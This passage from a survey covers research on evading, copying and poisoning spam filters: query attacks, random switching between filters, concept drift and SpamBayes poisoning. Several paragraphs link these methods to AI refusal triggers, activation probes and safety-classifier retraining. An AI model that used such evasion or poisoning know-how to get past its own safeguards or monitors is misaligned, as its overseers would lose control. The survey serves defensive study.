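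It can't get much worse than this, for the following reason. Say the score has to fall by R and the cheapest evasion makes m changes. At least one of those changes must lower the score by R/m or more. Now suppose the search has ended with more than 2m changes. Removing any one of them would get the message blocked, so any 2m of them together lower the score by less than R. Arrange these 2m changes in m pairs, and at least one pair must lower it by less than R/m. The spammer could have replaced that pair with the strong change from the cheapest evasion, so the search would not have ended. (If the two messages have some changes in common, the same argument works for the rest.)

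The spammer succeeds without learning the whole filter, which would be much harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If all the other weights are whole numbers and the threshold is 16, a word with a weight of 0.5 matters only in a message whose other words add up to exactly 16. Finding such a set among hundreds of words is a classic hard problem. This difficulty doesn't protect the filter, because a spammer has no use for a word that matters so rarely.

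### Tests on filters trained on Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek tried the yes-or-no method on the same two kinds of filter as in their good-word study, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages. They simulated the queries rather than sending mail to Hotmail. The simulated spammer could add or remove only words from a given list, which left almost all of the filters' features fixed. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, each time starting from one legitimate message and one spam message. They also shortened the search, for example by never retrying a change that had already failed.

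| Words the spammer could use | Filter | Words changed (median) | Cost above the minimum (median) | Queries (median) | Queries (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
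| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In the worst run, the spammer changed 50% more words than the minimum, compared with the theorem's limit of 100% more. A spammer who tried only 1,000 random words needed less than a tenth as many queries as one who tried the whole dictionary, and changed only a few more words. The maximum entropy filter was again easier to evade, because more of its features had large weights.

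These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the verdict. The simulated spammer could swap only words in the body of the email, and in these runs other features, such as those from the subject line, determined the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

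On a poster about the work, Lowd and Meek called a quarter of a million queries reasonable and suggested sending them in parallel. They had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and their good-word attacks, built for spam, needed fewer queries on the same data.

A spammer who can see scores doesn't need to search. In *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems in this field, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out that a spammer can work out a linear filter with D features exactly from D + 1 queries. For the three-feature filter, four messages are enough. An empty message scores −1, which is the offset. A message containing only "prize" scores 1, so "prize" has a weight of 2. Two more messages give the other weights.

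### Filters with a convex region

Lowd and Meek's two theorems apply only to linear filters. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result for continuous features to a larger family. If each message is a point with one coordinate per feature, a filter divides the space into a blocked region and an allowed region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear filter has a flat boundary, so both of its regions are convex. The larger family requires only one of them to be convex. For example, a detector that flags any network traffic too far from the average has a convex, ball-shaped allowed region and a blocked region that is not convex.

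If a filter has D features and its blocked region is convex, a spammer can test just 2D messages to learn whether any message within distance C of the original gets through. Distance here is a weighted sum of the sizes of the changes to each feature. Each test message raises or lowers one feature as far as C allows, and every other message within that distance is a weighted average of the test messages. If the filter blocks all 2D of them, convexity means it blocks the others too, so any evasion must be farther away than C. If it allows one, the spammer has found an evasion at distance C. The spammer then repeats the test with a larger or smaller C.

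The number of rounds, L, depends on how much the spammer knows at the start and how precise the answer has to be. If the highest and lowest possible values of the minimum cost differ by a factor of 1,000, and the spammer wants to get within 10% of the minimum, seven rounds are enough. With 1,000 features, that takes at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also designed a version that needs a number of queries proportional to L + D√L, where D is the number of features, and proved that no method can do better than roughly L + D in the worst case.

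If the allowed region is the convex one, single-feature changes may all fail even though some combination of them would get through. For this case, Nelson and colleagues had the attacker explore the allowed region with a random walk, cut away the part that could not contain a less altered message, and repeat. This takes about D⁵ queries for D features, ignoring smaller factors. That is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it is about 10¹⁵ queries, so the attack is impractical against a filter of that size.

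The measure of cost also matters a great deal. A longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), considers Euclidean cost, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It makes many small changes cheaper than one large change, so the cheapest evasion may lie in any direction and the 2D single-feature tests can miss it. For filters with a convex blocked region, the worst case then requires at least

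α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

With 100 features, an attacker who wants to get within 10% of the minimum cost faces a bound of about 10³⁷ queries (α is 5.8). For an attacker who accepts twice the minimum, the bound is only about 1.3 million. A filter can therefore be practically impossible to evade near the minimum cost and still be open to an attacker who accepts a higher one.

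In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues list the case where neither region is convex as an open question. They expected no general method to exist for filters with scattered allowed regions, because any search could miss a small pocket of allowed messages right next to the spammer's ideal advertisement.

### Evading a filter without copying it

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features first estimates all the weights, so the spammer ends up with a copy of the filter. Nelson and colleagues showed that a spammer can find one good message that the filter allows without building a copy, which would have to agree with the filter nearly everywhere. For linear filters, copying and evasion take about the same number of queries. For convex regions in general, copying can take exponentially many queries, while evasion under a linear cost function takes polynomially many. An operator therefore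 can't rely on a complicated boundary to keep attackers out.

An attacker who can't query the filter is much worse off, at least in theory. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) says the attacker's problem is then NP-hard in general, and credits Nelson and colleagues with the observation. But NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and some of the attacks in the good-word study worked without any queries.

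### Any filter that can be learned can be copied

Vorobeychik and Li instead asked how hard it is to train an imitation of the filter from examples of its verdicts, whatever the shape of its regions. In learning theory, which their answer relies on, a family of classifiers is efficiently learnable if some algorithm almost always finds a member of the family that is nearly as accurate as the best one, whatever kind of mail the examples come from. The number of examples it needs must be at most polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted shortfall in accuracy and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

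If the operator's filter comes from such a family, an attacker can provably copy it as precisely as desired. The attacker collects messages, records the filter's verdict on each, and runs a learning algorithm for the same family on these examples. The algorithm that gave the operator a good filter will also produce a good copy, because copying is the easier task. The family may not contain a filter that separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly, but it does contain one that matches every verdict, which is the operator's own.

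Vorobeychik and Li concluded that copying a filter is easy in practice, because the operator must have been able to learn it efficiently in the first place. They tested this on Enron email with naive Bayes and with a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. In each test, the attacker used the same algorithm as the operator. The results broadly matched the theory, and did so much more closely for the support vector machine, the more effective of the two algorithms, so better learning methods help attackers as well as operators.

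The theorem guarantees that the copy agrees with the real filter on average over the kind of mail the attacker collected. The copy could still be wrong about a particular altered advertisement, which may be unlike any of that mail. An attacker would therefore have to check the advertisement against the real filter, but could do most of the searching offline, where the operator can't see it.

### Choosing between two filters at random

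Could an operator spoil the copy by being unpredictable? Vorobeychik and Li considered an operator who has two filters and picks one at random for each message, choosing the first with probability p. If the filters disagree on a share Δ of all mail, the attacker's best copy will be wrong with probability

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

For filters that disagree on 10% of mail, choosing each with equal probability gives the attacker an error of 5%, and p = 0.8 gives 2%. The operator wants a large Δ, but two accurate filters can't disagree often. If each is wrong about 2% of mail, they disagree on at most 4%, and the attacker's error is at most 2%. In the Enron experiments, Vorobeychik and Li trained two filters on separate halves of the features. Switching randomly between them made the attacker's copy less accurate, but the benefit shrank as the filters received more training data and became more alike.

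The best policy depends on whether the attack is targeted. A targeted attacker looks for one message that gets past one of the filters. The other filter disagrees about that message with probability Δ, so if the operator chooses between the filters with equal odds, the message gets through with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 98% when Δ = 4%. Equal odds are still the best the operator can do with these two filters, regardless of which is more accurate. Vorobeychik and Li classed most spam as indiscriminate, and against indiscriminate attacks the operator should usually use only the better filter. They also noted the odd implication that more accurate filters do worse after a targeted attack, because they resemble each other more, but said this was no argument for using bad filters.

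Random switching is also weak against bulk mail. If only one of the two filters allows a message, about half the copies will still arrive, which may be enough for a spammer.

### What the theorems assume and how mail systems differed

The query theorems assume that an attacker can query an unchanging filter without penalty and always get a correct verdict. They also assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses and can set them freely, and that the cost function reflects how well the altered message still works. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that these conditions may not hold in practice, as did Nelson and colleagues.

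Attackers could query webmail filters freely up to a point, since anyone could open a test account. But Nelson and colleagues note that large numbers of queries take resources and arouse suspicion, and that attackers respond by opening several accounts or sending queries more slowly. The theorems count only the number of queries, not how conspicuous they are. The methods for convex regions are especially conspicuous because every query is a variation on the message the attacker wants to send. A personal filter like Graham's was even harder to query. A later section covers how many queries attackers have needed against AI safeguards.

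Mail filters also changed during an attack. If an operator retrained a filter every day, a spammer who needed 261,000 queries would have to send three per second to finish before the next version. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowing how to defeat a filter today would help tomorrow, and had no answer. Retraining is also risky for the operator. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the filter learns to treat every test message as spam, it may start blocking legitimate mail that resembles the harmless test messages.

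The theorem for yes-or-no features counts every change equally, which is a poor measure of whether a message still works. In the mortgage example, deleting the word "mortgage" counts as a single change and gets the advertisement through with a score of 1.0, but the recipient no longer knows what is for sale. Counting changes to some words more heavily can fix this, and Nelson and colleagues suggest doing so for the web address that the spammer wants people to visit. However, the proof of the factor of 2 requires all changes to count equally. The measure can also overstate how much the spammer loses by changing a word, since he loses almost nothing by using the synonyms and misspellings that Li and Vorobeychik studied.

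Knowing more of the features helped the simulated spammers little. The one with 1,000 random words knew only a tiny part of the Hotmail filters' vocabulary but did nearly as well as the one with a dictionary. The runs that failed were those in which features outside the spammer's control determined the classification. Even an attacker who knows all the features can query only real emails, and Nelson and colleagues point out that some combinations of feature values correspond to no email at all. This is a minor obstacle with a filter that counts words, because the spammer can add or delete almost any word separately, but a much larger one with a probe, because a chatbot user can't raise one activation by 0.75 and leave the other 4,095 unchanged.

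## 2004 to 2012: Changing spam, retrained filters and poisoned training mail

An unchanged spam filter can become less accurate over time because the mail it receives becomes less like the mail it learned from. Researchers call this change concept drift. Some of it would happen even if nobody filtered mail, because spammers find new products to sell, companies start newsletters and new people join a mail service. The rest happens because spammers notice that a filter is blocking them and rewrite their messages.

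Many early researchers treated spam filtering as a fixed problem of sorting texts into two classes. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, argued that this left out much of what makes filtering hard in practice, and collected evidence of how much spam changed within a single year.

### Change with and without an opponent

Even the proportion of spam varies. Fawcett combined an archive of spam from 2002 with his own legitimate mail from that year, and estimated that spam made up between 67% and 99% of each week's messages. The estimate is rough because the spam and the legitimate mail came from different people. In a naive Bayes filter this proportion sets the offset, which is 0.7 at 67% and 4.6 at 99%. A filter that kept the 67% offset in a week when 99% of messages were spam would score every message 3.9 too low, an error larger than the weight of "cash" in Graham's example.

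The words used in spam change too. "Nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam until fraudsters began asking for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. In the 2002 archive, the vocabulary of this scam surged in a single week in spring. In April 2003 spammers advertised packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive words were useful to a filter afterwards. Other topics, such as mortgages and pornography, never went away. These changes were not a reaction to filters. Probes can also face unfamiliar inputs without an attacker, and a later section describes how some fail on inputs much longer than their training examples.

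Fawcett also described how spammers responded to filters. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which email programs could easily block. When filters began to search the body of a message for words like "viagra", spammers put full stops inside the word or split it with invisible web code. Some filters then removed these insertions before checking the text and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also started adding common English words. Fawcett expected them to eventually get around every new kind of filter, and suggested that operators might hide their methods or update their filters faster.

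### How quickly filters went out of date

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises TREC, a series of evaluations that included spam filters for several years. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes tests in which each filter received messages in order of arrival. In one test, the filter learned after each message whether it was spam. In another, which *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) calls "delay", the filter learned this for only the first 10,000 messages. The public test mail consisted of all 75,419 messages that one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007.

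*Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports results for both tests on the public mail and on a private collection of about 162,000 messages. The error in this table is the chance that the filter gives a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message.

| Test mail | Error with feedback throughout | Error with feedback on the first 10,000 messages |
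|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 0.0093% | 0.0226% |
| Private collection | 0.0042% | 0.0568% |

Without further training, this filter's error more than doubled on the public mail and rose more than thirteenfold on the private mail. Sculley and Wachman attributed the difference to drift, but the filter with continuous feedback also had many more examples to learn from, which probably explains part of it. The frozen filters were still good. NIST published results for four University of Waterloo filters given the same test on the public mail, and the best one missed 0.08% of the spam and blocked 0.58% of the legitimate mail.

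New users were a bigger problem than the passage of three months. In a further test, Sculley and Wachman's filter received feedback on 30,388 messages, all addressed to one group of users. Its error was 0.01% on that group's mail and 1.9% on everyone else's. Training on everyone's mail raised the original group's error only slightly, to 0.012%.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured the effect of the training mail's age separately from its quantity. They trained on one month of mail at a time, using progressively older months, and always tested on the same recent month. For one person's mail, the error rose from 0.02% with the newest training mail to 0.2% with mail about six months old, then fell to 0.1% at seven months. For another person's mail, it rose only from 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, which is within the margin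 of error. They concluded that a filter trained on old mail can sometimes remain acceptable, contrary to what most people in the field assumed.

When Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained a filter on new spam and old legitimate mail, it learned to distinguish new messages from old ones instead of spam from legitimate mail. It relied on dates, server names and other clues in the message headers, and wrongly blocked far more legitimate mail. Removing those clues solved most of the problem, but updating only one kind of mail still increased errors on the other. A developer who adds newly discovered attacks to a refusal trigger's training data without adding recent harmless requests similarly risks blocking more harmless requests.

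The retraining method also affects a filter's accuracy. Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006), in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, tested a filter that compared each new message with stored examples. They used two streams of 10,000 emails, each covering a year. One version of the filter added the messages it had misclassified to its examples every day and chose new features every month. Its average error, counting spam and legitimate mail equally, was 5.6% on one stream and 6.1% on the other. A version that replaced all its examples each month with the latest 1,000 messages had errors of 13.4% and 13.9%, so discarding old mail made the filter less accurate. Delany and colleagues also rejected the common practice of retraining only after errors have risen, because users have already been affected by then.

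Filters worked well on real spam when they received steady feedback. Cormack and Lynam's *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* tested six open-source filters on the 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, when spammers were already padding their messages. The filters could remove 98% of the spam while losing 0.1% of the legitimate mail.

These tests all used archived mail, which spammers had written to get past the filters in use at the time, not the ones the researchers were testing. The results therefore can't show how quickly a filter fails once spammers respond to that filter.

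### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that learning methods designed for concept drift allow the data to change over time, but not in response to the filter. They modelled the spammer's reaction to the filter as a game. The filter earns one point for each correct verdict and loses one for each spam message it misses. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment. The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses points for every change made to a message. If the spammer loses one point per added word, it is worth adding up to 20 words to get a message through.

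A round of the game starts with an ordinary naive Bayes filter. The spammer's best response is to find the cheapest changes that bring a message's score down to the threshold, and to make them if they cost less than the message will earn. In the mortgage example, adding "agenda" and "attached" costs the spammer two points and lowers the advertisement's score from 2.5 to 0.5, below the threshold of 1.0. The spammer therefore adds the words and gains 18 points.

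The filter then responds to the padding. For any message x′ that the original filter would allow, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P_new(x′ | spam) = P(x′ | spam) + Σ P(x | spam), summed over every spam message x that the spammer would change into x′

Suppose that before any tampering, the message with all four words made up 1.65 in a million spam messages and 1 in a million legitimate ones. Its score was the logarithm of the ratio, 1.65, which is the 0.5 above. Suppose also that the plain advertisement made up 1,000 in a million spam messages. If the spammer now pads every copy, the four-word message makes up about 1,002 in a million spam messages. Its score rises to the logarithm of 1,002, or 6.9, and the filter blocks it.

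Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below use a penalty of 10 points for each false positive.

| What the spammer could change | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the responding filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
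| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter's response fully offset the attack that added words, and it also removed the ordinary filter's two false positives. In this model, a spammer always disguises a message when doing so is worthwhile, so an undisguised message that looks like spam must be legitimate. That reasoning is risky outside the model, because the filter would also deliver a plain advertisement from a spammer who hadn't bothered to add words.

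The gains depend on each side knowing the other's costs, and on the spammer knowing every weight in the original filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought that each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek found the assumption unrealistic, so they developed their query methods the next year. A spammer who is wrong about the weights will pad messages differently from the way the filter was designed to counter.

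Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds with the spammer adding words, and the filter's results alternated between two levels without settling. Words added in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words. Once the first set disappeared from spam, the filter counted those words as signs of legitimate mail again. The responding filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round.

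The game also assumes that the spammer has not tampered with the filter's original training mail. That assumption is unsafe for a filter that keeps learning from incoming messages.

### The dispute of 2006

By 2006, companies that sold spam filters disagreed publicly about whether spammers could "poison" a filter that learned from word counts. They used the term for both good-word attacks and attacks on the training data. In an example of the latter, if a user reported a padded spam message that had reached the inbox, the filter would learn to treat its innocent words as signs of spam and might block legitimate mail containing them.

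Graham-Cumming noticed that vendors' opinions on poisoning matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said such tricks had "little (if any) success", but that they were still very common in spam. Graham-Cumming also had an interest, as the author of POPFile.

The best evidence for harm to legitimate mail came from a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. Precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so a larger share of the blocked messages were legitimate.

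Graham-Cumming then tried to make a filter miss spam by corrupting its training. The filter retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. Graham-Cumming sent it additional spam messages, each with one random eight-letter word in the body, so that real spam words made up a smaller share of its spam training data. After 341,700 of these messages, 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, compared with about 7 before. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have stopped the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The evidence for and against this conclusion came from experiments and companies' statements, and did not show that spammers had damaged a working filter this way.

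### A hundred messages to disable SpamBayes

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, described a much easier attack. They imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, for instance weekly, on all the mail its users receive. The attacker can choose the text of an email but not its headers, and the organisation correctly labels every attack email as spam. The attacker wants the filter to send legitimate mail to the spam folder, either to frustrate users into switching the filter off or to hide a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

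SpamBayes first gives each word a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam training messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate training messages that contain it. If a training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "agenda" occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, its score is 0.05. If the attacker sends 101 emails that contain "agenda" along with most other English words, the score rises to 0.51, so the word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. The score of a rarer word that occurs in 10 legitimate messages and no spam rises from 0 to 0.91.

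Nelson and colleagues tried this on email from Enron with added spam, using 10,000 training messages. Each attack email contained either a dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions. When emails with the Usenet words made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They thought most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. However, the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the training messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail together, so an operator who looked at message sizes could easily have spotted them.

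A focused attack uses only words that the attacker expects to appear in one particular legitimate message. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 such messages and trained the filter on 5,000 others. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker removed it from the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Like the earlier attacks, these were simulations, but they showed that poisoning a filter could take about a hundred messages instead of hundreds of thousands.

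### Two defences against poisoned mail

The first defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how each message affects the filter before allowing it into the training data. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the new one, and compares their mistakes on 50 further messages. It repeats this with five random samples and rejects the new message if it makes the filter too much worse.

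Each dictionary email made the small filter classify at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages correctly on average, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. A cutoff between these figures caught every dictionary email and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. The defence failed against focused attacks. A focused attack makes the filter misjudge a future message, so tests on existing mail may not reveal its effect.

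The second defence moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam might still score higher than legitimate mail even if the old thresholds no longer fit. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up just 1% of the training mail, so users would have had to sort through that spam themselves.

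### How quickly to retrain

If an operator rarely retrains a filter, each new trick works until the next update, and the filter falls behind on new products and new users. Fawcett wanted faster updates for this reason, and Graham-Cumming called regular retraining vital against good-word attacks. But retraining on recent mail also trains the filter on messages that spammers wrote.

Careful labelling doesn't prevent poisoning, because the attack emails in the SpamBayes study were correctly labelled as spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not help either, since an attacker can try to write poisoned messages that the current filter misclassifies. Incorrect labels also do harm. In the TREC tests, a single German stock tip, apparently spam but labelled legitimate, caused a visible jump in the error of all Sculley and Wachman's filters, though they later recovered.

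Anyone who runs a learned refusal trigger faces a similar choice about whether to train it on users' requests. If developers write all the training examples, users can't poison the detector through their requests, but developers have to discover a new attack before they can train the detector on it. Training on users' requests can shorten that delay, which matters if a classifier needs rapid retraining, as in a 2026 case covered in a later section. But it also gives attackers a way to influence what the detector learns.

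## 2003 to 2024: Lost legitimate mail, sender reputation and the cost of sending spam

Mail providers usually prefer to let some spam through rather than lose legitimate mail. A user can quickly delete spam from the inbox but may never learn that a filter removed a job offer, and the employer will probably assume that the offer arrived. Providers came to judge messages by their sender as well as their content, which made spam harder to disguise and more expensive to send.

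### How sure a filter should be before it blocks

Suppose that blocking a legitimate message does c times as much harm as delivering a spam message, and that a certain message is spam with probability P. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × c, because the message may be legitimate. Delivering it has an expected cost of P × 1. Blocking is the better choice when

P > (1 − P) × c, or equivalently P > c / (1 + c)

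If the two errors are equally bad, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Graham's threshold of 0.9 is right for someone who thinks a lost message is 9 times as bad as a delivered spam. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99. In a filter that adds up log-odds, the threshold is the natural logarithm of c, which is 2.2 for Graham's filter and 4.6 when c is 99.

The formula assumes that the filter's probabilities are accurate. Naive Bayes filters tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 because they treat related words as independent evidence. Fewer than 99% of the messages such a filter scores at 0.99 may be spam, so an operator has to check the threshold against labelled mail.

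The right value of c also depends on the kind of spam. *The War Against Spam*, by the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, suggests filtering phishing more aggressively than advertisements, because an unwanted advertisement is only annoying, while a phishing message that tricks someone into giving away passwords or money can do severe harm. If c is 100 for advertisements and a missed phishing message does 20 times as much harm as a missed advertisement, c is 5 for phishing, and the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.83.

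### How much of the blocked mail is legitimate

The false positive rate alone doesn't show what share of the blocked mail is legitimate, because that also depends on how common spam is. If r is the share of all mail that is spam, t the share of spam that the filter catches and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(legitimate | blocked) = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + t × r]

The table applies this to a filter that catches 99% of spam and blocks 0.1% of legitimate mail.

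| Share of mail that is spam | Legitimate messages blocked, per million received | Spam blocked, per million received | Share of blocked mail that is legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 891,000 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 500 | 495,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 | 99,000 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 990 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |

Fawcett's estimates for mail in 2002 fall near the top of the table. The bottom row fits the opening section's example of an AI system for which one request in 10,000 was harmful.

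When spam is very common, the few legitimate messages that get blocked are also hard to find. In the first row of the table, a user would have to look through about 8,900 blocked messages to find one that was legitimate.

### Measured false positive rates

Somanchi (2015) reported on Google's Gmail blog that under 0.05% of wanted mail landed in the spam folder and that spam made up under 0.1% of the average inbox. For someone who receives 20 wanted messages a day, 0.05% would be three or four misplaced messages a year. The blog gives no method for these figures, and false positives are difficult to count. Taylor and colleagues note that people rarely feel the need to check their spam folders, and take this as a sign that Google's filter makes few such mistakes. But they also mention that many users hardly ever look there, so mistakes could go unnoticed.

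Independent testers know which messages are legitimate, so they can count how many a filter blocks. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones to eleven products over 16 days in May 2026. Nine products blocked no legitimate mail and caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam. The open-source filter Rspamd blocked 39 legitimate messages (3.31%) and caught only 68% of the spam, while its premium version blocked two (0.17%) and caught 93%. A product with no false positives among 1,177 messages could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.25%. The published results may also make the industry look better than it is, because half of the products that Răileanu and Luca tested were entered on condition that their results stayed private.

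Răileanu and Luca rank products by the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of legitimate mail blocked. Because the test contained 83 times as much spam as legitimate mail, one blocked legitimate message lowers a product's score as much as about 410 missed spam messages.

*Addressing Email Loss with SureMail* (Agarwal, Padmanabhan and Joseph, 2007) measured email for several months and found that between 0.71% and 1.02% of it vanished without reaching any folder or notifying the sender or recipient. Spam filtering was a significant cause but not the only one, so these figures are an upper limit on what filters silently removed.

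### Junk folders, corrections and allow lists

A junk folder lowers c, the average harm of a false positive, because the recipient can still find the message. If c falls from 100 to 10, the operator can lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.91 and catch more spam.

Gmail's "Report spam" and "Not spam" buttons let users correct individual mistakes and supply training data. By 2015 the filter could take personal preferences into account, since one person may want a newsletter that another considers spam. Users can also create a rule that keeps a sender's mail out of the spam folder. But according to Incogni's *Gmail spam filter*, they can't adjust how strict the filter is, so Google in effect chooses one threshold for everybody and lets users make exceptions.

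Users correct only some of a filter's mistakes. Taylor and colleagues describe what can happen when a new kind of spam reaches inboxes and fewer than half of the recipients report it. If the provider treats all unreported inbox mail as legitimate, most copies of the new spam enter the training data with the wrong label. The problem is worse for legitimate mail marked as spam, because so few people look through their spam folders. Google used several rules of thumb to choose training messages more carefully.

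### Rejecting openly or discarding silently

The sender of a message that lands in a junk folder doesn't know it is there. When one mail server delivers a message to another, the receiving server replies with a code that accepts or refuses it. If it refuses the message, the sending server is responsible for telling the author. If it accepts the message and later classifies it as spam, it can send a notice, called a bounce, or discard the message silently. But spammers forge return addresses, so bounces go to strangers.

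Network operators argued about these choices in April 2006 in *Spam filtering bcps*, a discussion on the North American mailing list NANOG. One administrator doubted that a server should keep the connection open while it scanned a message just so that it could refuse it. Another replied that existing software already did this. In a further NANOG message, an administrator defended discarding identified spam without notice, arguing that nobody could always follow the mail standards strictly. Jim Shankland argued instead, in a post to NANOG, that a provider that blocks mail on little or no evidence should at least let the sender know.

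Under the mail standard, in a passage quoted on NANOG, servers should silently drop a message only when there is "very high confidence" that it is seriously fraudulent, and should bounce hostile mail only if the notice is likely to be useful. Jisc, which advises British universities on their networks, similarly recommends refusing unwanted mail without generating bounces and, where that is impractical, silently destroying some messages.

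Open refusal helps spammers as well as honest senders. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge. After each batch, an infected computer reported which addresses had accepted the message and gave an error code for every failure. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam during delivery, so Storm's operators could see that it had failed. Gmail accepted much of it and then moved it to junk folders, so Storm's reports would have counted it as delivered.

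A spammer with a Gmail account could still check where a test message had landed, so Taylor and colleagues wanted to reveal as little as possible beyond that. Sorting the spam folder by score would help users find false positives, but it would also show spammers how close each test message had come to the inbox. They had the same concern about putting scores in message headers.

According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google now gives senders a code and a reason, such as missing proof of identity, when their mail fails a technical requirement. These explanations reveal nothing about how the filter scores text. An honest company can use them to fix its mail system. A spammer can too, but then has to send under an identity that Google can track.

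### Judging the sender

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) described a formula Google used to classify sending domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) as "spammy" or not. Google counted how much spam and how much legitimate mail came from each domain and each IP address, using its automatic classifications and its users' reports. It sent mail from sources with a very low reputation straight to spam. Because Google pooled the reports, complaints from a few recipients could protect the rest.

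A word-scoring filter can add reputation simply by letting the sender's record set the offset. The offset is log(0.99/0.01), or +4.6, if 99% of the sender's past mail was spam, and −4.6 if 1% was. The mortgage advertisement's words scored 2.5, so it would score 7.1 from the first sender and −2.1 from the second. With a threshold of 1.0, the first sender would have to add seven words as innocent as "agenda" to get through, instead of the two needed without reputation. The second could send the advertisement unchanged, which is useful if the sender is a real mortgage broker.

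Many providers also used shared blocklists of addresses that had sent spam. Kanich and colleagues monitored one list that held between four and six million addresses at any time. For 10,879 receiving domains, they compared the share of an infected computer's spam that got through before and after its address was listed. The share fell at most domains, although filters that had learned to recognise the text could have caused some of the drop.

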